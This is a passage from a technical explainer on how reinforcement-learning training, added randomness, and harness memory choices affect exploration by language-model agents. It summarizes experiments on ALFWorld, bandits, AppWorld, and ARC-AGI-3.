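Here p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. When p is 5%, a group of 8 attempts has about a 34% chance of containing both successes and failures, and a group of 32 has about an 81% chance.

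| Success rate per attempt | Mixed group with 8 attempts | Mixed group with 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 33.7% | 80.6% |

The rarer success is, the larger a group must be to be likely to contain both successes and failures. For an 80% chance of such a mix, a group needs 32 attempts at a success rate of 5%, 161 at 1% and 1,609 at 0.1%. On a hard-exploration task, where an untrained agent might succeed once in a million attempts or less often, no practical group size is large enough.

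### Two ways to reward novelty

An exploration bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it succeeds. Training adds the bonus to the task reward, so attempts that all failed can still earn different totals. This shapes the model's habits, and the agent no longer receives the bonus in use. UCB's bonus instead raises an option's score at the moment of choice.

A count-based bonus pays the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited:

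b(s) = β / √N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, and β scales the bonus. With β = 0.01, the bonus is 0.01 on the first visit, 0.005 on the fourth and 0.001 on the hundredth.

Useless changes also create new states. If the kitchen has ten jars that can each be open or closed, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, and the formula counts each as a separate state. Given enough steps, an agent could earn 10.24 by trying them all, compared with 1 for finding the key. The program could treat all the arrangements as one state, but then someone would have to decide which differences matter.

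A prediction-error bonus pays the agent for being surprised. A second model predicts the next observation, written as a list of numbers, and the bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and the result:

b = ‖ô − o‖²

Here o is the observation and ô is the prediction. An agent earns a bonus for opening an unfamiliar drawer, but the bonus fades as the predictor learns what is inside. It doesn't fade for events that stay unpredictable. If a lamp is on (1) or off (0) at random each turn, the best constant prediction is 0.5, and the error is 0.25 every time. The agent can therefore keep earning the bonus by watching the lamp. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random static.

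### A list of things to discover

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues avoided both problems by rewarding only discoveries on a prepared list:

coverage = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ]

M is the number of items on the list, and the term in the sum is 1 if trajectory τ reveals item cᵢ and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds 9 of 20 items earns 0.45, and it earns nothing for rearranging jars unless that is on the list.

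Training with GRPO on task reward alone made two models explore less in a test of exploration without a task. Average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89.5% on the same test.

Some of that drop reflects agents that stopped early. In ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 63.4 steps before training and 7.4 afterward. In one ALFWorld example, a task-trained model wrote "done" after its first observation. Training on tasks may have taught these models to do little when they have no task, which is different from searching badly for something they need.

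Ye and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of training, with five attempts at tasks for every attempt at free exploration. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rates, including on TextCraft, a crafting game with hidden recipes.

| Training reward | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.9% | 5.2% | 34.1% | 23.4% |
| Task only | 84.6% | 54.9% | 82.2% | 73.9% |
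| Coverage only | 49.7% | 26.1% | 70.3% | 48.7% |
| Task and coverage | 90.5% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 77.2% |
| Task and coverage, with a chance to explore first | 92.7% | 56.9% | 89.0% | 79.5% |

Mixed training helped even though it left fewer attempts for the tasks themselves, but the gain on ScienceWorld was negligible. In the last row, the agent explored before it received its task and wrote a summary to use later. Those extra actions make the row less comparable with the others. The model trained only on tasks did not improve when given the same chance to explore first, averaging 73.5%.

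In failed runs, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63.4% with task-only training to 24.9% with mixed training, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%. The two agents failed on different sets of tasks, so the comparison is not perfectly matched.

Too much exploration during training can lower task success. With five exploration attempts for every task attempt, success on ALFWorld was 79.5%, lower than with task reward alone. Poor exploration can also lower success. When untrained Qwen3-4B explored first and then used its own notes, its average success fell by 2.2 percentage points, whereas notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised it by 8.6 points.

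The main obstacle to using this reward elsewhere is making the list. Ye and colleagues used a program to extract rooms, objects and possible actions from each game's internal state. A live website or an unfamiliar laboratory has no such record, so someone would have to explore it to write the list. But the agent needs the list only during training. When Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed the conditions for actions or added distracting objects in ALFWorld, the agent with mixed training lost less of its performance than the one trained only on tasks.

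### Penalizing repeated observations

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, published in October, propose a reward that needs no list. They argue that paying for novelty can draw an agent toward states that have nothing to do with its task, so they penalize repetition instead:

b = −γ if the new observation has already appeared in the episode, and 0 otherwise

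The penalty for each repeated observation, γ, is 1/40 of the reward for success, so 20 repeated observations in an episode subtract half that reward.

If every episode had the same length, this penalty would favor the same runs as an equal bonus for each new observation, because every observation is either new or repeated. But when an agent can finish early, the bonus rewards it for rearranging jars before picking up the key, while the penalty gives it no reason to delay because it can never add to the agent's reward. Even so, an agent that doesn't know where the key is can avoid the penalty just as well by rearranging jars as by walking to the study.

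In a controlled comparison, Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without, using PPO, a method in which a second network estimates the expected reward. In unfamiliar ALFWorld scenes, the penalty cut the share of steps with repeated observations from 61.8% to 36.6%. The agent trained with it visited 6.88 distinct locations instead of 4.87, and saw the object it needed in 85.9% of episodes instead of 64.8%. Its success rate also rose, after its exploration had begun to change. That order fits their explanation, though they trained only one agent of each kind.

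With 300 training steps, the method reached 94.0% on ALFWorld, compared with a published 86.7% for GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. On WebShop, a simulated store, it reached 78.3%, compared with 65.0% for GiGPO. Less repetition probably doesn't explain the WebShop gain, because repetitive actions were nearly as common with the penalty (40.8%) as with a copy of GiGPO that the team trained itself (43.3%).

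In the DeLoop experiments, training with GRPO and a loop penalty also reduced repetition without raising success. Reducing repetition may help more in ALFWorld because finding an object there often requires going somewhere new.

The penalty can also discourage useful tests. ALFWorld returns the same message, "Nothing happens," for every impossible action, so the second failure in an episode reduces the agent's reward even if the agent tried something different. This teaches the agent to check whether an action is possible. But if the agent had five keys and one lock, trying the wrong keys would also produce repeated messages, even though each failure would rule out a key.

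### Better scores on bandits, with less exploration

Bandits make it easier to see what an agent has learned, because the experimenter knows the best option. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandits of 50 rounds and tested them for 300. They compared several training signals:

- the reward from the bandit itself
- a score based on the chosen option's true average, which removes the luck in individual rewards
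- a reward of 1 whenever the model made the same choice as UCB
- worked examples of UCB calculations for the model to imitate

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on five options with noisy rewards. A suffix failure here means never choosing the best option from round 150 to the end.

| Agent | Choices of the best option | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 0% |
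| Trained on the bandit's reward | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Trained on true averages | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained on UCB's worked examples | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Training lowered regret but made the model more likely to abandon the best option permanently. The difference is only three runs, 6 of 64 (9.4%) versus 3 of 64 (4.7%). The model trained on the bandit's own reward failed this way as often as UCB did, so the evidence for unusually greedy behavior is stronger for the model rewarded for matching UCB.

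That model's written reasoning suggests why. It usually cited this formula:

score = x̄ᵢ + C √(ln(nᵢ + 1) / nᵢ)

Unlike UCB's bonus, this one leaves out the total number of rounds, so it doesn't grow while an option goes untried. Suppose C is 0.5 and option A fails on its only try. A's score then stays at 0.42. If option B's average settles near 0.5, the scores never favor returning to A.

The reward for matching UCB did little to discourage this shortcut, because UCB chose the option with the highest average reward in 83.3% of the first 50 rounds. A model could earn most of the reward by always choosing that option. Average reward and average agreement with UCB can therefore be high even when an agent misses the few exploratory choices that determine whether it recovers from bad luck.

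### Reasoning that becomes repetitive

Training can also narrow what the model writes before it acts. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on bandits, two grid games and WebShop. Early in training, the models' reasoning on the bandit task varied, but later it repeated nearly the same phrases. The paper calls this the Echo Trap, in which training keeps reinforcing a pattern that once earned a reward.

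Rewards within a group often became more uniform before performance collapsed. When PPO was used to train an agent on FrozenLake, where the agent sometimes slips at random, the spread in rewards fell sharply around step 40 and the average reward collapsed around step 90. A narrow spread doesn't always mean that training is failing, because a model that has mastered its tasks also earns similar rewards each time.

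The team then trained only on tasks whose attempts had the most varied rewards. On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the experiment. This filtering helped less with GRPO.

The same group found a less visible form of repetition a year later. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe models whose reasoning varies in wording but hardly depends on the situation. They split the variety in a model's reasoning into two parts:

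H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) measures the total variety of the reasoning Z. It is the sum of I(X; Z), the part that depends on the input X, and H(Z | X), the variety that remains when the input stays the same. Suppose an agent has four stock phrases. If it picks one with equal probability in every room, H(Z) is 2 bits, all from H(Z | X). If each of four equally common rooms always produces its own phrase, H(Z) is also 2 bits, but all from I(X; Z).

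The researchers estimated the part that depends on the input by checking whether they could match a piece of reasoning to the task that produced it. Their best measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while measures of entropy had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The relationship is modest, but it gives some reason to doubt that more varied text means better exploration.

*RAGEN-2* traces the problem to groups of attempts with similar rewards. The task then gives the model little or no direction, but other parts of the training still change it. These include the penalty for moving away from the original model and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more words. Neither depends on whether the reasoning fits the room. Training on the tasks with the most varied rewards improved both the measure and task performance.

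### Paying for information used in a later attempt

An agent that finds the study just before its steps run out has learned something useful for its next attempt. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, built a training method called LaMer that rewards this. The agent gets up to three attempts from the same starting state and writes a reflection after each failure. Leaving out a further discount for time within an attempt, the return credited to the first attempt is:

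G₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃

With γ = 0.6, a failed first attempt gets a reward of 0.6 if the second attempt succeeds, or 0.36 if success comes only on the third. Ordinary GRPO would give the first attempt a reward of zero in both cases.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and measured the share of tasks it solved within one, two and three attempts:

| Environment | Attempts allowed | GRPO | GiGPO | LaMer |
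|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1 | 22.9% | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Sokoban | 2 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Sokoban | 3 | 27.0% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 1 | 36.3% | 52.0% | 44.1% |
| MineSweeper | 2 | 40.0% | 54.9% | 66.4% |
| MineSweeper | 3 | 40.4% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 1 | 72.9% | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| WebShop | 2 | 73.0% | 74.6% | 84.4% |
| WebShop | 3 | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but much better by the second. An agent that gives up some immediate success to gather information would produce this pattern. LaMer's runs were also more varied than those of ordinarily trained agents, but less varied than those of the untrained model.

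But Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, has no hidden information. LaMer still gained 13.5 points there between the first and third attempts, so part of its advantage must come from learning to correct mistakes. Its reflections may account for some of the gains in the other games too.

LaMer used the same number of attempts for each training update as the standard methods but took about twice as long, because its attempts had to run one after another. Like Go-Explore, it needs an environment that the program can reset.

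### Larger groups with no bonus

In September 2026, Pu and colleagues argued that agents trained only on final success had seemed limited partly because training used too few attempts at each task. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks, with 32 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test at the end and 0 otherwise. They kept the hardest tasks, used each batch of attempts for only one update, and added a weak penalty for moving away from the original model.

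Average success on the standard test rose from 32.4% before training to 83.2% after it, and on a harder test from 19.7% to 66.1%. Both models had the same limits on steps and context. The trained model also solved more of the standard test in one attempt than the original did in four, so training did more than make the original's occasional successes reliable.

Success on the standard test fell from 79.5% to 63.1% when Pu and colleagues trained with 8 attempts per task instead of 32. They measured both results with a shorter limit on steps. The smaller groups also provided a quarter as many attempts in total, so some of the 16-point difference may come from having less training data. A fair test would give the smaller groups four times as many training steps. They also trained only one model in each setup.

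Giving partial credit for passing some tests made little difference, with success at 77.7%. Removing the hardest tasks lowered success to 73.5%. The hardest tasks kept producing mixed groups after the easier ones had become too easy, which supports keeping them.

The approach also worked on software repair. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 31.3% to 47.9% with groups of 16. In addition to scoring the final result, the reward there subtracted 0.2 from runs that produced no usable change.

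None of these comparisons included an exploration bonus, so they do not show whether one would have helped further. They also began with models that could already solve some of the tasks. On AppWorld, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten training steps. Larger groups can reveal rare successes, but a task with no successes still needs another source of guidance. Even on AppWorld, the approach took 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU hours.

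### The effect of random rewards

An agent that improves after training hasn't necessarily learned anything from the reward. In September 2026, Che, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by including rewards that carried no useful information. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next observation from recorded ALFWorld steps. One version rewarded predictions that matched the true observation, another rewarded predictions that matched an observation from a different step, and a third decided each reward by coin flip.

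They then gave the model household tasks with a list of allowed actions and sampled 64 attempts at each. Pass@64 is the share of tasks solved at least once in those attempts. For the two shuffled versions, they calculated rewards as usual but assigned them randomly within each group.

| Training reward | Success in one attempt | pass@64 | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
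| Match with the true observation | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19.4% |
| Match with the wrong observation | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Coin flip | 30.4% | 87.2% | 19.5% |
| Match with the true observation, shuffled | 28.4% | 71.5% | 23.3% |
| Match with the wrong observation, shuffled | 31.7% | 75.6% | 21.9% |

The coin flips raised pass@64 from 56.2% to 87.2% and cut the share of steps spent in loops from 24.7% to 1.9%. If the researchers had tested only rewards for correct predictions, they could easily have attributed these gains to better knowledge of the environment.

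Correct predictions still produced the highest success rate in one attempt. The shuffled rewards worked less well than the original ones, which suggests that attaching each score to the prediction that earned it helps, even when the target is wrong.

The reason the coin flips helped so much is unclear. They don't favor any answer on average, but each group still changes the model, and the training also included a small entropy bonus and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The agent produced far fewer failed actions afterward, so some of the gain may come from following the game's command format more reliably. The agent also compared possible actions more often in its reasoning.

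Shuffled rewards are as random relative to the predictions as coin flips, yet pass@64 was 12 to 16 points lower after training with them. One reason could be that coin flips almost always give a group a mix of rewards, while shuffling changes nothing in a group whose scores are all the same. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

The model practiced predicting observations, not completing household tasks, and it still succeeded in fewer than a third of single attempts, so the result does not mean that random rewards can replace task rewards. A high pass@64 reflects variety across separate attempts, which may not help an agent that has only one attempt.

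The experiment suggests that comparisons with an untrained model can mislead. Ye and colleagues and Dupty and colleagues both compared their methods with agents that had also trained on the task, so the general effects of training can't easily explain their gains. But neither team tested an agent that received random bonuses or penalties, which would help show whether the gains depend on what the extra reward is for.

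## Adding randomness and forcing untried actions

Exploration bonuses work by retraining the model. A developer can also push an agent toward new actions by adding randomness while it runs, and the effect depends on where the randomness enters. For the agent that keeps pulling the locked kitchen drawer, the harness could raise the temperature so that the model picks less likely words more often. It could replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, or choose at random among several plans the agent has written. It could return a false result, such as that the drawer opened. It could also restart the whole run, since the model's early choices will probably differ.

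### Different words for the same action

Temperature, τ, divides the model's logits before they become probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σᵤ exp(z_u / τ)

Here z_v is the logit of word v, and the sum covers every possible next word. If there are only two possible words, with logits of 3 and 1, the model picks the word with the higher logit 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% of the time at 0.5, and 73% of the time at 2.

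But the environment responds to whole commands. Suppose the model writes "pull the drawer", "open the drawer" and "try the drawer" each 30% of the time, and "leave the kitchen" 10% of the time. The wording varies, but the agent stays at the drawer 90% of the time. Even if a higher temperature made all four commands equally likely, it would stay there 75% of the time.

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested how temperature affects Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. One test was a bandit with five buttons and 500 rounds, run 20 times at each temperature. The other was TextWorld, a set of text-based cooking games scored out of 100.

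| Temperature | Bandit: choices of the best button | Bandit: suffix failures | TextWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 90% | 39.4 |
| 0.7 | 10.0% | 90% | 30.7 |
| 1 | 13.1% | 85% | 14.3 |
| 1.5 | 67.5% | 0% | 0.0 |

At a temperature of 0, the bandit figures are consistent with the model pressing one button for all 500 rounds in every run, with that button being the best one in 2 of the 20 runs. At a temperature of 1.5, the model tried other buttons because they had color names, so changing one word changed the action. In TextWorld, the same temperature produced commands that were invalid or made no sense.

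Raising the temperature also does little to make an agent use what it has found. Engländer and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at five temperatures from 0 to 1 on the command-line tasks with planted solutions, and it used the solutions about equally often at each. Its use of them rose from 37.1% to 53.3% when they instead added a message, as soon as it found a solution, asking whether anything it had seen might be relevant.

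High temperatures can help when something filters the model's outputs. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), a model compared several candidate actions before taking one. Performance rose from 52.6% at a temperature of 0 to 60.0% at 1.25, then dropped sharply at 1.75, where too few candidates were usable.

### Random actions and random plans

If a task requires one exact sequence of ten actions, with four choices at each step, choosing actions at random succeeds about once in a million tries (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).

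Now suppose the agent can write five sensible plans, one of which is right, and picks one at random. If it carries out each step correctly 95% of the time, it completes all ten steps of the right plan about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Its overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, or about one attempt in eight.

The improvement comes from the model's knowledge, which has already ruled out almost all of the million sequences. If none of the five plans is right, picking among them will never find the right sequence, but random play eventually would.

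### Forcing the agent to try everything once

Schmied and colleagues compared seven remedies for greediness on their ten-option, 50-round bandits. The most effective was having the software try every option once at the start, which brought the largest Gemma 2 model close to UCB.

Another remedy was epsilon-greedy, a standard method where the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise makes its usual choice. Schmied and colleagues set ε to 0.1, and other values worked no better. With ten options, the chance that a particular one comes up at random at least once in 50 rounds is then about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), whereas forced trials reach every option within ten rounds.

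The third was an exploration bonus of +1 during training each time the agent tried an option for the first time in an episode. With the bonus, the agent tried 70% of the options, compared with 50% under ordinary reinforcement learning, and had lower regret.

The other four were shuffling the options' names at every step, adding a summary of past results, asking the model to correct its first answer, and taking a majority vote among 16 answers. A majority vote seems unlikely to reduce greediness, since it favors whatever the model already tends to choose. The paper describes the effects on exploration as varied, but gives a number only for the bonus and shows the rest in a chart.

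Epsilon-greedy is also inefficient without a language model. Gurjar and colleagues ran the standard algorithms 1,000 times each on the five-button bandit. The greedy rule had suffix failures in 46.5% of runs. Adding random choices, at a rate that started at 10% and then declined, halved this to 23.0%. But regret fell only from 48.5 to 45.0, compared with 17.6 for UCB. Random choices often go to options the agent already has good reason to think are poor.

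Longer tasks have too many possible actions for an agent to try them all. Gurjar and colleagues propose a method called DORA, in which the model decides at each step whether it needs to explore. If so, the model lists 20 possible actions, and the program discards any that the agent has already tried after the same observation. The program then picks one of the rest at random, favoring those whose wording the model gives the highest probability.

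With DORA, Qwen2.5-7B's score on TextWorld rose from 29.2 to 45.4. When the program chose uniformly at random from the same kind of list, the score fell to 15.3. Forcing the agent to try something new therefore helped only when the model guided the choice.

DORA also reduced repetition, but this did not always lead to success. On ALFWorld's household tasks, it cut the number of loops by Llama-3.1 8B from 811 to 111, but the model's average score rose only from zero to 2.8%, equivalent to completing one task in 36.

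### False observations in a lockbox

In May 2026, Zenkri and Brock reported in *Probing an Embodied LLM* that false observations could raise an agent's success at a mechanical puzzle. The puzzle is a lockbox with four moving parts, each with two positions. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent has 20 actions to move the target part.

On a real robot, OpenAI's o1 solved the lockbox in 8 of 10 trials, whether it saw camera images or received an exact description of every part's position. It needed at most 11 actions to succeed with images, but up to 15 with the description. This was surprising because o1 misjudged the results of 21.7% of its actions when it used images, compared with 4.9% when it used the description.

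Zenkri and Brock suspected that the mistakes themselves were helping, and tested this in a simulation with GPT-4o. After each action, the simulator reported the opposite of the true result with a fixed probability, from 0% to 60%, with 30 trials at each level. GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials with accurate reports and in about 66% when 40% of the reports were false. The success rate fell at higher levels. Loops, which they define as sequences of at least three actions that recur in the same trial, were about 26% less common at the 40% level than with accurate reports.

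Because the researchers controlled the noise, this is good evidence that false reports raised GPT-4o's success on this simulated puzzle. It only suggests that they did so by breaking loops. Loops and success had a correlation of −0.69, but a trial ends when the agent succeeds, so early success also leaves less time for loops. The evidence is weaker still for the robot, which used a different model and had only ten trials per condition.

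Zenkri and Brock point out that the result is not evidence of better reasoning. A report that is false half the time carries no information, so GPT-4o had almost no useful feedback when 40% of reports were false. The four parts have only 16 possible arrangements, so an agent moving them almost at random might often succeed within 20 actions. Comparing GPT-4o with a random agent would have tested this.

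Random actions could break a loop without giving the agent false information. In the house with the hidden key, for example, a false report that the bedroom shelf was empty could keep the agent away from the key for the rest of the run.

### Varying the plan before the action

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues applied the randomness to the model's strategy in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (March 2026). At each step, the model writes a short strategy at a high temperature, usually 1.2, and then an action at a lower temperature, usually 0.7.

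In one example, an agent using a phone app has to save a note as a .txt file. In 16 actions sampled in the ordinary way, the model tapped slightly different points on the file name. With Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), the model spread its taps around the dialog box and found the menu that changes the file type.

SGE is a training method, used here with GRPO. In some training attempts, the model also sees a strategy that failed earlier and has to criticize and improve on it. The table shows success on unfamiliar tasks in a single attempt. The models trained with ordinary GRPO also wrote a strategy before acting, so the instruction to write one does not explain the difference.

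| Tasks | Model | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coding problems | Qwen3-4B | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone apps | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household tasks | Qwen3-4B | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| AppWorld, easy tasks | Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

SGE also helped models learn to solve problems they couldn't solve before training. On the coding problems used for training, the untrained model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training, the GRPO model solved 64% in a single attempt and the SGE model solved 73%.

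Randomness accounts for only part of these gains. On especially hard coding problems, results got worse when Szot and colleagues removed the review of earlier strategies, and also when they kept the temperature fixed, whether high or low.

Before training, sampling the strategy at a higher temperature made a single attempt less likely to succeed but raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would. That tradeoff is worthwhile in training, where the model can learn from one success, but not for an agent that gets only one attempt. The method also depends on the model having useful plans to choose from, and it barely helped a model with 600 million parameters.

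### Restarts and parallel attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Engländer and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5% of the ordinary Terminal-Bench tasks in one attempt and 67.5% at least once in ten. If every task had the same 44.5% chance, the model would have solved 99.7% of them within ten attempts. The shortfall means the model almost never solves some tasks, even with repeated attempts.

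*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, went from 27% to 59% on a set of web research questions when given eight attempts. A question counted as solved if any attempt was correct, but in practice someone has to pick the correct one. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), agents choosing among their own attempts consistently scored lower than they would have if any correct attempt counted. Parallel attempts are most useful when a program can check the answers.

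The attempts can also differ by design. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that some questions are best answered at a low temperature and others at a higher one, which is a reason to spread the attempts over several temperatures. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) compared ways of using 100 agents that all ran the same 27-billion-parameter model. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested that arrangement.

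Whether to restart a run depends on how long success usually takes. Suppose 60% of runs find the key within 20 steps and the rest stay in the kitchen forever. One run of 100 steps succeeds 60% of the time, while at least one of five 20-step runs succeeds 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). But if the key is always 30 steps away, the five short runs never succeed.

Experiments also show that restarts can help or hurt, depending on their number and timing. On a shape-packing task with a total budget of 100 million tokens, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that three sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 30 failed runs at points where a restart looked worthwhile. Starting over with the remaining budget succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. But always restarting at step 10 lowered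 expected success by 7 percentage points, partly because it also interrupted runs that would have succeeded.

Some of the benefit of restarting doesn't come from randomness. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) attributes most of the gain in its experiments to budget that agents left unused when they quit. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a program stopped software repair runs that it predicted would fail. Restarting from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to only 66.8%, but passing information from the stopped run to the new one raised it to 71.8%.

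### When a random action is worth the risk

Random actions are most useful when an agent is repeating itself, many of the alternatives are reasonable, and a mistake wastes only one step. They waste steps when the agent already has the right plan. Suppose it has the right plan for the ten-step task, but the harness replaces 10% of its actions with random ones. One random action in four is correct, so each step is correct 92.5% of the time, and the agent completes all ten steps in only 46% of attempts. A harness can avoid much of this loss by adding randomness only when it detects a loop.

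The risk is much greater when an action cannot be undone. Suppose an agent manages a mailbox with 20 commands, one of which permanently deletes messages. If 10% of its actions are random, it has a 0.5% chance of choosing that command by accident at each step, and about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Limiting the random choices to commands that only read messages would remove this danger.

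Restarting the agent doesn't bring the messages back, and ten agents sharing the mailbox would multiply the risk, so each would need its own copy. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns both the agent and its environment to an earlier point. Agents completed more tasks with it than when they continued or restarted from the beginning with notes. However, a system like this can only restore what it controls. If the agent may do permanent damage outside the copy, it is safer to generate several plans and reject the dangerous ones before carrying any out.

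## Memory and what the agent is allowed to see

Random actions can get an agent to stop pulling a locked drawer, but the agent seldom needs them if it can still read that the drawer is locked. In the DeLoop deletion test, removing the record of an action made a model about 15 times as likely to repeat it. The harness controls which records the model can read, so changing the harness can make the same model look much better or worse at exploring.

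### What an agent still knows at step 40

Suppose the agent looking for the key finds the kitchen drawer locked at step 3. At step 8, it reads a note in the bedroom that mentions a spare key in a blue jar. It reasons that the jar is probably in the kitchen and plans to look there after searching the study. At step 40, it has finished searching the study and must choose its next action.

With full history, the model reads every earlier action and observation, including the locked drawer and the note about the jar. This works until the history no longer fits in the context window.

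With truncation, the harness drops the oldest messages. If only the last 20 steps fit, the model reads steps 20 to 39. Its context no longer includes the drawer or the note, and the agent may not detect that anything is missing.

With compaction, the model might read a summary of steps 1 to 30 and then steps 31 to 39 in full. The summary could include the bedroom search and the locked drawer but leave out the jar, which may not have seemed important when the model wrote the summary.

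Many models write private reasoning before each action, and the harness can keep or discard it separately from the rest of the history. If the harness discards the reasoning but keeps all the rest of the history, the agent can still read the note about the jar, but it has to work out again that the jar is in the kitchen and that it should go there.

An agent can also write its own notes, usually in a file. Notes can remain available after earlier steps have dropped out of the context window, and they can record failures as well as successes. The ARC-AGI-3 agent that Frieder describes saves the guesses it has ruled out alongside the rules it has confirmed. But notes contain only what the model chose to save, and a false note can mislead the agent for hours, as in the Gemini Pokémon run.

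With retrieval, the harness stores records outside the context window and a search brings some of them back. The harness can keep every record this way, but the agent benefits only if the search finds the right one. A search for "key" would find the note about the jar, but a search for "kitchen" might miss it.

### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two of these choices on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and left it with a record of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 boards at once, while a complete game usually takes well over 100 actions.

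OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI explains that Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn, so it thought less before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

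OpenAI says that both changes helped but gives no separate score for either, so we can't tell which mattered more. The result may also be partly specific to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trains them with access to their earlier reasoning and with summaries of long conversations, so the official harness put Sol in conditions it had not been trained on. A model with different training might lose less performance.

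Even so, the same model nearly tripled its score without any encouragement to explore, so much of what looked like a failure to learn the games came from forgetting what it had learned.

### When summaries help and when they hurt

Compaction helped Sol, but in the DeLoop experiments it roughly doubled the share of runs in which Qwen3-8B looped. These results are compatible because the two teams compared compaction with different baselines. OpenAI used truncation, which deletes old steps without summarizing them, while the DeLoop team used the full history, which keeps the details a summary omits. Both results are consistent with full history working best, followed by compaction and then truncation, although neither team tested all three together.

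The DeLoop harness also began summarizing much earlier than OpenAI's, once the history passed 4,096 tokens, which is about the length of one ARC-AGI-3 board. OpenAI's limit was 175,000 tokens, so Sol could read far more of its recent steps word for word. OpenAI measured scores, not loops, so its results don't rule out that compaction caused some extra loops in Sol's runs too.

Summaries seem to do most harm when they are the only record an agent has left of its run. In an experiment with PRO-LONG, the harness that gives an agent a searchable log of its whole run, Fox and colleagues lowered the limit at which GPT-5.5's history was compacted into a summary, in steps from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. Without the log, the agent's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games fell with each reduction. With the log, it scored 41.2% at the highest limit and 44.3% at the lowest. The lower limits had only one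 run each, but the open model Kimi K3 showed the same pattern.

### Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, called the provider adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
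|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
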